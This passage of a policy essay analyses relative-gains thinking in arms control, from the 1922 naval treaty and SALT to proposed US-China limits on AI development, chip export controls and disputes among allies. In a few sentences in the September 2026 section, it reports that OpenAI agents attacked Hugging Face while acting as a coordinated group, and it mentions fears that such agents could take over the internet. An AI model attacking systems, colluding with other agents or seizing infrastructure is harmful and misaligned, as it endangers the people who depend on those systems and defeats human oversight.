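Japan's leaders also expected to do worse in an arms race. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese navy, thought his country was "simply not up to it" (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*). President Warren Harding had told a friendly journalist that the United States would race in earnest if the other countries refused to agree.

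By the 1930s, Japan's naval leaders doubted that the United States would pay for a large fleet, so they no longer thought a race would leave them worse off. The powers had also started competing in cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty did not limit. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, that it would end the treaty, and Hull's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) expressed American regret the same day. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that his government's aim was the "discontinuance of the ratio system." After the required two years' notice, the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

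In talks on a replacement naval treaty, Japan proposed an equal ceiling for all fleets. The larger navies would have had to scrap ships to meet it, while smaller ones could have expanded. Davis, the chairman of the American delegation, replied, "Equal armaments do not insure equal security" (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). He argued that a country with a naturally strong position would have far more ships than it needed for defense if its navy equaled those of less protected powers. The United States offered instead to cut every fleet by the same proportion, which would have preserved the existing ratio between them. Both governments said they wanted equal security, but each proposed a formula that suited its own interests.

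Maurer and Maurer conclude that major arms control agreements have depended on rivals' fear of American power. The case fits that conclusion, but they also credit the treaty to voters and politicians in all three countries who wanted to spend less on warships. Militarists had gained influence in Japan by the mid-1930s and might have rejected the ratio even if the United States had kept building.

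### The missile ceilings of 1972

SALT I froze missile launchers at unequal levels, allowing the Soviet Union about 2,350 and the United States about 1,700. American advantages in long-range bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit, made up for the difference. The United States had roughly three times as many bombers and about twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

Senator Henry Jackson objected that this balance would not last, because the Soviet Union would learn to put several warheads on each missile and would then have the technology as well as more missiles. In September 1972, the Senate voted 56–35 for his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that did not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Jackson was right about the technology, since the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads in the mid-1970s.

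In 1974, the two governments agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers. The next treaty, SALT II, kept the totals equal but let the Soviet Union have 308 very large missiles of a type the United States did not have. Jackson opposed that treaty too, and the Senate never approved it. Equal limits are easier to defend to a legislature than a trade of one advantage for another, but critics can still point to differences that the totals don't reflect.

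### A deal that leaves China second

In an agreement between the United States and China, the freeze would put China in A's position. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place.

Chinese reactions to an American proposal that September fit this view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing had dismissed the plan in those terms. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

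The suspicion extends to arms control in general. Leading Chinese military strategists have described it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American recalls mentioning US-Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." These statements may also be attempts to get better terms.

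Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. Suppose B in the example threatens to hold A to 20 units instead of 50 if A refuses the freeze. Refusing would then leave A behind by 20 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, so A would do better to accept the freeze and be behind by 10 to 1. Harding's threat to outbuild Japan worked in a similar way.

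A must believe that B will carry out the threat if A refuses and will not carry it out if A agrees. The second is harder to believe if B cares about relative gains, because holding A back would help B whether or not A agrees. Amodei's plan has this weakness because it would withhold chips from China anyway, which leaves less to offer in return for slowing down. A would also have reason to leave the agreement once it could make enough chips of its own.

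### Guarantees built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden uses. The paper also describes several "balance of power guarantees" that would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI, some of which would need these processors.

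The simplest term is a cap on the size of training runs, but better algorithms would keep raising what a run of that size can achieve. The side with more chips could also do more of the research that finds better algorithms. If A had 10 units of computing power and B had 100, and each could use at most 8 for a training run, A would have 2 left for research and everything else, while B would have 92. A cap on total computing power would reduce this advantage. States could instead cap what AI systems can do, but the tests would have to work even when a developer wanted its system to score badly.

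Another option is a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding a license that the chips need to run. The two sides would not have to agree on who was ahead, because a bloc that thought it was falling behind could use its veto to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. The drawback is that each bloc would give the other the power to shut down part of its economy.

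If the processors also enforced a set of rules, changing the rules could require the signatures of all or most members. A state that wanted to leave would then have to stockpile chips that lack the processors, which would give the others time to react.

Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer what they call a sovereignty guarantee. The leading state would promise not to threaten other states, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents, but could otherwise keep advancing. This is risky for a lagging state because nobody can list in advance every technology that might defeat a deterrent. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the lagging state would be far behind and would have less to bargain with. It therefore has reason to press early for a balance of power guarantee. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative.

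### Sharing the benefits

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario that combines a one-sided limit with benefit sharing. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless the United States slows its AI development. The United States agrees and lets China check that it has done so. China might also get the previous generation of American models or some of the income from American growth.

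The leader in this story slows down and also compensates its rival, which it would do only if it took the threat of war seriously. The compensation may also be worth little. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke assumes, a year-old model would be no better than what China already had, while a newer one would help China catch up.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments jointly back the world's best AI lab. Both would then have a stake in the leading systems, though one might still put them to better military use than the other.

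Atkinson (2026), in *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question*, proposes judging any economic agreement by whether it strengthens or weakens China's "national power industries," especially compared with America's. An agreement that gave China chips or advanced models would probably fail this test. Medicines would help China's army less, so they are safer to offer as compensation, but China may not accept them as a substitute for computing power.

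### When the balance is hard to measure

Realists can also object that no formula stays balanced when AI capability changes every month and rivals cannot measure it reliably. The United States and China might not even agree on the starting point. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports that a Chinese state research institute credits China with about 39% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States with 31%. AI Frontiers puts the United States about ten times ahead. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts as AI computing, but negotiators would have to agree on a definition before they could set a ratio.

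American estimates also differ from each other. In 2025, the Trump administration thought the Chinese company Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, has proposed selling AI chips to China only while American computing power is at least ten times China's. AI Frontiers warns that an error in a yearly estimate would have effects for years, because the chips would stay in use.

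Testing the models directly may not help much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that tests are especially difficult between adversaries. Even a perfect count of chips would become misleading as algorithms improved. If A got twice as much from each chip and B did not, B's lead of 10 to 1 in chips would be worth only 5 to 1. Counting battleships, as the naval treaty had done, also became a poorer guide to naval strength as aircraft improved. Battleships were the main targets of the Japanese aircraft that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

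Supporters of a limit reply that the terms can change too. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would adjust its limits on computing power as AI changes, and Finke imagines raising a ceiling in steps. But each adjustment reopens the argument over who gains more, and a state that benefits from the old terms has reason to delay the change.

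The gains also do not have to balance exactly, because a state with a moderate k will accept somewhat less than its partner gets. A shared danger makes an unequal agreement even easier to accept. If the three-year limit also spared A and B an expected loss of 20 units each, it would be worth 26 to A and 23 to B. B would then accept at any k up to about 7.7, even though the gap would still be 3 units. A government that did not believe in the danger would still count the gains as 6 for A and 3 for B.

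## The argument that restraint would hand the advantage to China

In American politics, the case against restraint is usually a case about China. Its supporters seldom mention anarchy or relative gains. They say that if the United States slows down, China will win. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. China will not restrain its own AI development.
2. China is close enough behind the United States to overtake it.
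3. The lead matters enormously, because the leader could dominate its rivals.
4. Restraint would cost the United States its lead.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of developing AI too quickly.

In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk to America (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). In Congress, John Moolenaar's proposal to keep American computing power at ten times China's rests on the same fear.

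AI companies used the argument earlier. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warning that China would use a lead in AI to build "next-generation cyberweapons." She thinks the companies adopted the argument partly to win government support and keep regulators away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much more detailed version in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to build it first.

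### The September 2026 calls to slow down

Two years later, some of the same companies asked to slow down. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together as a devoted group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

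Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed soon after noon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in the evening, according to the timeline in Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

Amodei did not propose a halt. His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
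- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with their governments' help.
- Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also accepted most of the argument about China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes him agreeing with Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger." Amodei concluded that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. He thinks the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead, so his main disagreement with Bessent is over the fourth premise.

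President Trump told reporters on September 13 that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speaker on stage, and Trump told the crowd that Amodei's words "won't stop our progress" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

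Anyone who thinks the catastrophe will not happen can accept the fifth premise without argument, because any Chinese lead is worse than no risk. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that a country can win either by supplying the free model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would hinder both. Congress was unlikely to overrule the president, as *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described it as divided and inactive on AI.

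### Will China restrain itself?

Beijing's initial response supports the first premise. On September 14, the Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as "fearmongering," according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

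But the premise could mean either that China is unwilling to slow down alone or on American terms, or that it would be unwilling even if the United States verifiably did the same. The ministry's reply is good evidence only for the first, because Trump rejected a slowdown too and Beijing had no serious American offer to answer. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the reply probably reflects current tensions more than a permanent position. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), he says Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

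China already restricts its AI companies for its own reasons. Since 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public any generative AI that could influence opinion. These rules mostly concern the content the systems produce. They show that Beijing can control its developers, but not that it would accept a limit on how capable their models become.

Chinese officials and scholars seem ready to discuss much smaller steps. Xi Jinping wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety," according to Paul Triolo, an adviser quoted by Forlini, but the two governments had not even agreed on which models to test or how. Chen expected them to discuss a promise not to weaponize AI, and ways to keep terrorists and criminals from using it against banks or power grids. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests that experts from both countries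 compare safety tests and rehearse responses to accidents together. Xiao also wants a channel for discussing AI incidents, because one side could mistake the other's malfunction for an attack.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, met Communist Party advisers and the directors of Chinese AI labs in 2026. He wrote in Townhall that the Chinese side complained about export controls and then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. Beall proposes a "competition floor," above which the two countries would compete without restraint and below which they would coordinate on weaponization and runaway AI, because an accident at a Chinese company would threaten Beijing as well.

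A government could accept all of these steps and still race, so they are weak evidence that China would accept a limit. They would, however, create some of the contacts that a limit requires. Even Bessent conceded in October that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

### How far behind is China?

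Finke uses Emberson's estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Estimates like this usually compare when each country's released models first reached the same score on a set of tests. If an American model reached a score in January and the first Chinese model to match it appeared in August, the gap is seven months. Researchers then average the gaps over many models.

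In August 2024, Werner estimated that China was about a year behind on public tests. A later figure suggests the gap may have shrunk, but the two figures may be based on different tests.

The true gap is probably wider, because the tests don't cover unreleased models. Chinese companies also train their models on the answers of American models, a shortcut known as distillation. This may raise the Chinese models' test scores more than their ability to do new research.

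Test scores also don't measure how widely people use the models. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can modify, three billion times in six months, according to Leavy. Bauschard points out that the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might also release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October, without changing the balance of power.

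Overtaking is harder than catching up. A follower can copy the leader, but once it draws level it has to find the next improvements itself, which takes a lot of computing power. The American lead in chips, about ten to one by American estimates, would then be a major advantage. The second premise is therefore more convincing as a claim that China could draw level than that it could pull away, unless the United States stopped for a long time.

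### What chip controls change

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a complete ban on such sales. It cites an estimate that American production in 2025 equaled 3.67 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. Each B300 is about five times as powerful as the 910C, the more advanced of the two chips Huawei was making, so American production equaled about 18 million 910Cs. Even on SemiAnalysis's estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips, the ratio of American to Huawei production was more than 20 to 1.

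If the United States already owns ten times as many chips as China and adds more than 20 times as much computing power each year, China will fall further behind unless it gets foreign chips. Chinese developers have depended on foreign chips, and American Compass reports that they allegedly trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese ones.

Chinese companies can still get some advanced chips. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung describes an active black market and a compliance failure at TSMC that gave Huawei millions of them. Some Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have reportedly rented them through American cloud services. Washington has also wavered on its export controls. In April 2025 it announced a ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision a few months later. It then suspended for a year a rule covering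 the affiliates of blacklisted companies, in return for China suspending its controls on rare earths. The American controls also depend on allies whose companies lose sales because of them.

Chip controls matter to the argument because they are a way to stay ahead without hurrying. If they work as well as their supporters hope, the United States can slow down a little and keep its lead. If many chips reach China despite the controls, that lead is fragile and the second premise looks stronger. It is hard to believe both that the controls give the United States a decisive advantage and that it cannot delay a few months for safety.

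The controls make a mutual limit harder to negotiate because they come first among the complaints Beall heard. They also give Washington something to offer or to threaten with, as in Goldstein and Salib's proposal.

### Is a Chinese lead worse than haste?

The third premise is strongest if a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Amodei makes a more modest claim, that China could dominate democracies militarily with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that a better model is not enough, because a country also needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones, and military units that know how to use them. He would accept that a lead was dangerous if it let China do something specific that the United States could not counter, such as disabling American weapons through cyberattacks.

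He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. Amodei partly answers this by saying that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and could dominate democracies if they avoided those risks. But his answer assumes that American companies are the safer developers, and the break-ins of 2026 that worried him involved American models.

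Judging the fifth premise requires estimating how much slowing down would change the chances of a catastrophe and of a Chinese lead. Suppose it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 points. Slowing down is then better if a Chinese lead would be less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If slowing down lowered the chance of a catastrophe by only 1 point, a Chinese lead would have to be less than a twentieth as bad.

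People at Anthropic disagree about the size of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Mok. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small." A pause is worth much more if Hubinger is right, provided that researchers would use the time well.

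### Three proposals that the argument runs together

"Restraint" can mean that the United States slows down regardless of what China does, that it slows down by less than its lead, or that both countries slow down together. The table shows how a seven-month US lead would change over two years in each case. It measures progress in months at today's pace and assumes that both countries would otherwise advance equally fast.

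| Policy | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 24 | 24 | 7 months |
| The United States stops for a year alone | 12 | 24 | 5 months behind |
| The United States works at three-quarters speed alone | 18 | 24 | 1 month |
| The same, but half of China's progress depends on America's | 18 | 21 | 4 months |
| Both work at half speed | 12 | 12 | 7 months |

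The argument works best against a long one-sided halt, but it may be weaker even there. Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies distill America's closed models, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). If so, an American slowdown would eventually slow China too, as in the fourth row of the table. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on America's, and the table's figure of one half is only an illustration.

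The argument fails against a slowdown shorter than the lead, because the leading country would stay ahead. Aschenbrenner valued a large lead partly because the United States could use some of it to make AI safe. But a lead of seven months leaves little room to slow down. Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two," which is longer than the whole lead. With a lead this short, an error of three months in the estimate would also matter a great deal.

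Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. On the figures above, a three-month pause would still leave it four months ahead. Amodei rejects a pause and wants to seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls. He insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

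The United States would not lose its lead under a mutual limit that China kept. Anyone using the argument against such a limit would have to show that China would refuse even a fair and verified one, which nobody has tested, or that it would cheat and get away with it. JD Vance's worry that China might not pause too is a good reason to demand inspections, but it is a reason to refuse a limit only if inspections cannot work. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as young, so the risk of cheating remains a serious objection, but it has little bearing on restraint that both sides observe.

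### The same argument in China

A Chinese opponent of restraint can use the five premises with the countries reversed. They can argue that the United States will not restrain itself, as its president keeps saying, that it is ahead, that its lead would let it dominate China, that Chinese restraint would make that lead permanent, and that American domination would be worse than the risks of haste. Werner warned in 2024 that Chinese leaders who believed what American companies were saying about AI might reason this way.

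The reply Beall got in Beijing, about how nuclear coordination had ended for Moscow, implied that arms control had been a trap for the Soviet Union. History offers some support for this. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and it collapsed four years after signing. But its economy was already failing, and a longer arms race would have cost it more. The remark is also a single anecdote told by an American.

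*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence of the mood among Chinese engineers. Zhang translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu wrote that other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off, so he had to join the "cruel arms race." He thought that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu does not speak for DeepSeek or Beijing, but commenters mostly supported him and a state-owned news outlet covered the post sympathetically.

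Zhang thinks Chinese analysts distrust American warnings because they look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot against China, and miss how sincerely many Americans believe them. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead."

Chinese state media also cite the shared danger to argue against American racing. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes an expert who says no winner can escape AI's risks. The article appeared in the Global Times the same day the Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering.

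The American and Chinese versions of the argument contradict each other, because the same mutual limit cannot both let China overtake the United States and make the American lead permanent. When both countries work at half speed, the United States is still seven months ahead after two years. That outcome should reassure Bessent, and Beijing has most reason to refuse it.

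## Relative gains among allies

The United States also argues about AI with countries it has promised to defend. It has pressed allies to give up sales to China, and in January 2025 it announced a plan to ration the chips some of them could buy. Realists expect such disputes to be milder than those between rivals but not to disappear. They reason that alliances can end, so sensitivity to relative gains (Grieco's k) stays above zero even between allies.

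### When an ally's gain helps

Joanne Gowa argued in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994) that trade makes both partners richer, and that each can spend some of the gain on its armed forces. A state that trades with an adversary therefore helps pay for an army it may have to fight, while trade with an ally strengthens an army on its own side. Gowa concluded that governments should trade more freely with allies than with adversaries.

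Her argument fits the formula V − rW if r can be negative. Suppose an agreement gives the United States 4 and Japan 6, and each unit that Japan gains adds 0.2 to American security while the alliance lasts. The agreement is then worth 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 to the United States. If the alliance broke up and each unit that Japan had gained reduced American security by 0.5, the same agreement would be worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. On average, Japan's gain helps the United States as long as the chance of a break-up is below about 29%.

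Gowa expected the effect to be strongest in a world of two superpowers, where allies are less likely to change sides. She and Edward Mansfield found support for this in eight decades of trade between major powers, but later studies disagreed about whether allies trade more. Long (2003) argues in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* that the effect should depend on whether allies have promised to fight for each other, which many alliances do not require. Even a clear correlation would leave some doubt about the cause, since governments may prefer to ally with countries that already matter to their economies.

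### Japanese industry around 1990

American fears of losing ground to Japan led to the two allies' worst quarrel of the late 1980s, over the FSX fighter aircraft. Japan had wanted to build the plane alone, but in 1988 the State and Defense Departments persuaded it to accept joint development based on the American F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department objected that the F-16's technology would help Japan build airliners to compete with Boeing's. Mastanduno (1998) recounts in *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship* that the economic agencies forced the security agencies to reopen the agreement in 1989, seriously straining relations with Japan. Washington then withheld some of the flight-control software and secured about 40% of the production work for American companies.

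In a 1991 study, Mastanduno compared the FSX with satellites and high-definition television. In 1990, Japan opened most government satellite purchases to foreign bidders under threat of American trade sanctions. Japanese manufacturers were not yet competitive, so American companies stood to win the orders. High-definition television promised large sales of displays and chips, some with military uses. American electronics companies asked for more than $1 billion in public support for it, but President George H. W. Bush's administration turned them down.

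Mastanduno found that American officials worried about relative gains in all three cases, but the worry shaped policy in only two. In the third, television, officials who opposed subsidies for particular industries prevailed, even though television technology could be applied in other fields at least as easily as satellite technology. Concern about relative gains therefore explains the officials' debates better than it explains the resulting policy.

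If the United States had feared Japan's future military strength, the Pentagon should have led the opposition to the FSX, but it had negotiated the agreement. The critics feared that a weapons project would help Japan's civilian industry, which reverses the usual realist worry that civilian gains will become weapons. Chinworth, an analyst of Japan's defense industry, says American critics made a similar charge, that Japan used the security relationship for economic gain. Liberman objects that earlier studies of relative gains claimed too much because they did not separate policies aimed at security from those aimed at prosperity. The two aims are hard to separate completely, because by the time of the FSX dispute the Pentagon was also worried about needing Japanese chips for its own weapons.

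In a later article, Mastanduno suggests that allies also quarrel because they expect their alliance to survive it. By the late 1960s, the American alliances in Europe and Asia looked stable, so Washington had less need to use trade to hold them together, and industries hurt by imports demanded more help. If he is right, a trade dispute may be a sign that two governments take their alliance for granted.

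### Three motives

An ally that complains about an American AI policy may fear American power, want the business for its own companies, or fear depending on a supplier that could cut it off. The complaint may sound the same in each case, but each motive would lead the ally to behave differently.

| Motive | What the government should do | What should satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the partner's power | try to slow the partner down, even at some cost to itself | limits on the partner's gains |
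| Commercial rivalry | protect its own companies, even against harmless competitors | more sales, or compensation for lost ones |
| Fear of dependence | pay extra for a second supplier | a reliable source that the partner does not control |

Dependence can be dangerous even when the gains are equal. Suppose an agreement to use American AI is worth 5 to Europe and 5 to the United States, so relative gains give Europe no reason to refuse. But if there is a 10% chance that Washington will later cut off access, and Europe would lose 60 if it did, the expected loss is 6. That is more than the gain of 5, so Europe should refuse. Mastanduno credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the basic account of how states exploit such unequal dependence. Hirschman's main example was Germany, which expanded its trade with weaker countries in Eastern Europe in the 1930s and used that trade to make them politically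 dependent.

### Chip-making machines

American controls on China depend on the Netherlands and Japan, because ASML and several Japanese companies make machines that Chinese chipmakers cannot easily replace. The United States restricted its own companies first, in October 2022. Lam Research, a large American manufacturer, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales the following year. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023, after months of American pressure. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of the American approach in the Cairo Review, describes both countries as unwilling participants. In 2025 they were still resisting controls based on how a Chinese customer would use a machine, as well as limits on what their own citizens could do for Chinese companies.

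American manufacturers therefore bore the first losses. ASML lost sales of its more advanced machines, but Chinese customers rushed to buy the older ones it could still legally export, and in early 2024 China accounted for almost half of the company's sales of new machines. Each further restriction the United States demanded threatened more of those sales, as well as the income from servicing machines already in China.

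Fear of China's power seems to explain Washington's pressure on allies better than commercial interest does, though American toolmakers did want foreign competitors to face the same limits. Washington pressed hardest over advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. No American company makes these machines, so blocking their sale to China won no orders for an American competitor.

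The Dutch objection looks mostly commercial. In 2023, ASML shipped its newest type of lithography machine to Intel, an American company, before any other customer. If the Dutch government had feared American power, it would have had reason to delay that sale. Japan has more reason to compare its losses with American losses, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with two American companies, Lam and Applied Materials.

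An American offer to replace the lost income would be a good test of why the Dutch and Japanese governments object. If they dropped their objections, their main concern was money. If Japan accepted only when American companies gave up equivalent sales, it cared about its companies' position relative to their competitors. A government that refused even generous compensation might object to letting Washington decide what its companies can sell.

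### The tiered chip rule

In its last days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule," which divided the world into three groups. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying advanced American chips. A group of 18 close allies and partners could buy them almost freely. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if their government signed an agreement with Washington. Cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed these limits.

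The middle group included Israel, Switzerland and several NATO members, among them Poland and Portugal. India and Israel complained about being left out of the top group, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU members differently, and argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

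Fear of allied power does not explain the ranking well. If Washington had worried that an ally might become a rival in AI, it should have limited chip exports to Britain, France, Japan and South Korea before Portugal, but all four were in the top group. Fear that chips would reach China through other countries is a more plausible explanation in general, though the Carnegie Endowment considers the risk of smuggling low in Poland, Portugal and Switzerland.

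Other parts of the rule seem designed to keep the industry at home. American cloud companies with trusted status had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States and could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The Carnegie analysis found that the 7% limit would have added little security, because a 25% cap on the whole group and other safeguards already applied.

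Washington's response to a middle-group country that tightened its customs checks would have helped identify the motive. Promotion to the top group would have suggested that Washington cared mainly about smuggling, while a demand for lower tariffs or more American investment would have suggested that it wanted bargaining power. The rule itself described no route to the top group.

This test never happened, because the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration turned to separate deals, and in November 2025 it approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with up to 35,000 chips for each company. Neither country has a mutual defense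 treaty with the United States. Gowa's theory would predict better terms for firm allies, but these deals seem to have depended more on what each buyer could offer.

### Europe's search for alternatives

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories," data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That September, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French company that develops AI models. These projects could reduce Europe's reliance on American clouds and models, but they still need chips from Nvidia.

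Europeans had new reasons to worry about dependence on the United States. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court itself. In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out force, even against allies. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, and then withdrew the threat.

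For Denmark, fear of American power is no longer absurd. But European governments have mostly tried to build up their own AI and seldom tried to slow America's. The most effective way for them to slow it would be to withhold ASML's machines from the factories that make American chips, and they have not done this.

Commercial rivalry is harder to rule out, since European companies would profit from public money spent in the name of independence. Procurement rules would be useful evidence of a government's motive. A government that mainly feared an American cutoff should accept a Canadian or South Korean supplier that did not depend on American technology. If it also excluded those suppliers, it would probably be protecting its own industry.

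### Early access to the strongest models

The Cairo Review essay warned in 2025 that companies would stop releasing their most advanced systems and that allied governments would not know how advanced AI had become. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organizations, most of them American. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, while banks and officials elsewhere in Europe pressed for access.

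Early access improves security because an organization that gets the model first can repair its software before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic said it restricted access to give defenders that head start. Each additional user also makes theft or misuse more likely, so a company could keep the group small without wanting to weaken any ally.

Comparing similar applicants would help to identify the motive. If a German bank waited longer than an American bank with equally good security, nationality mattered, although the reason might be commercial preference or pressure from Washington. The terms that excluded countries accepted would help to identify their motives. A government worried about attacks might settle for prompt repairs to the software it uses, but one that wanted its own companies to build products with the model would not. A government that feared dependence would want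 a guarantee that access would continue during a political dispute.

### A common position toward China

The Netherlands and Japan could weaken American policy toward China without leaving their alliances with the United States. The Carnegie Endowment warned that if Washington also restricted chip sales to close allies, the two countries might refuse further limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China, or even undo existing ones, which would help Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. Washington could respond by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, but this would deepen the dispute.

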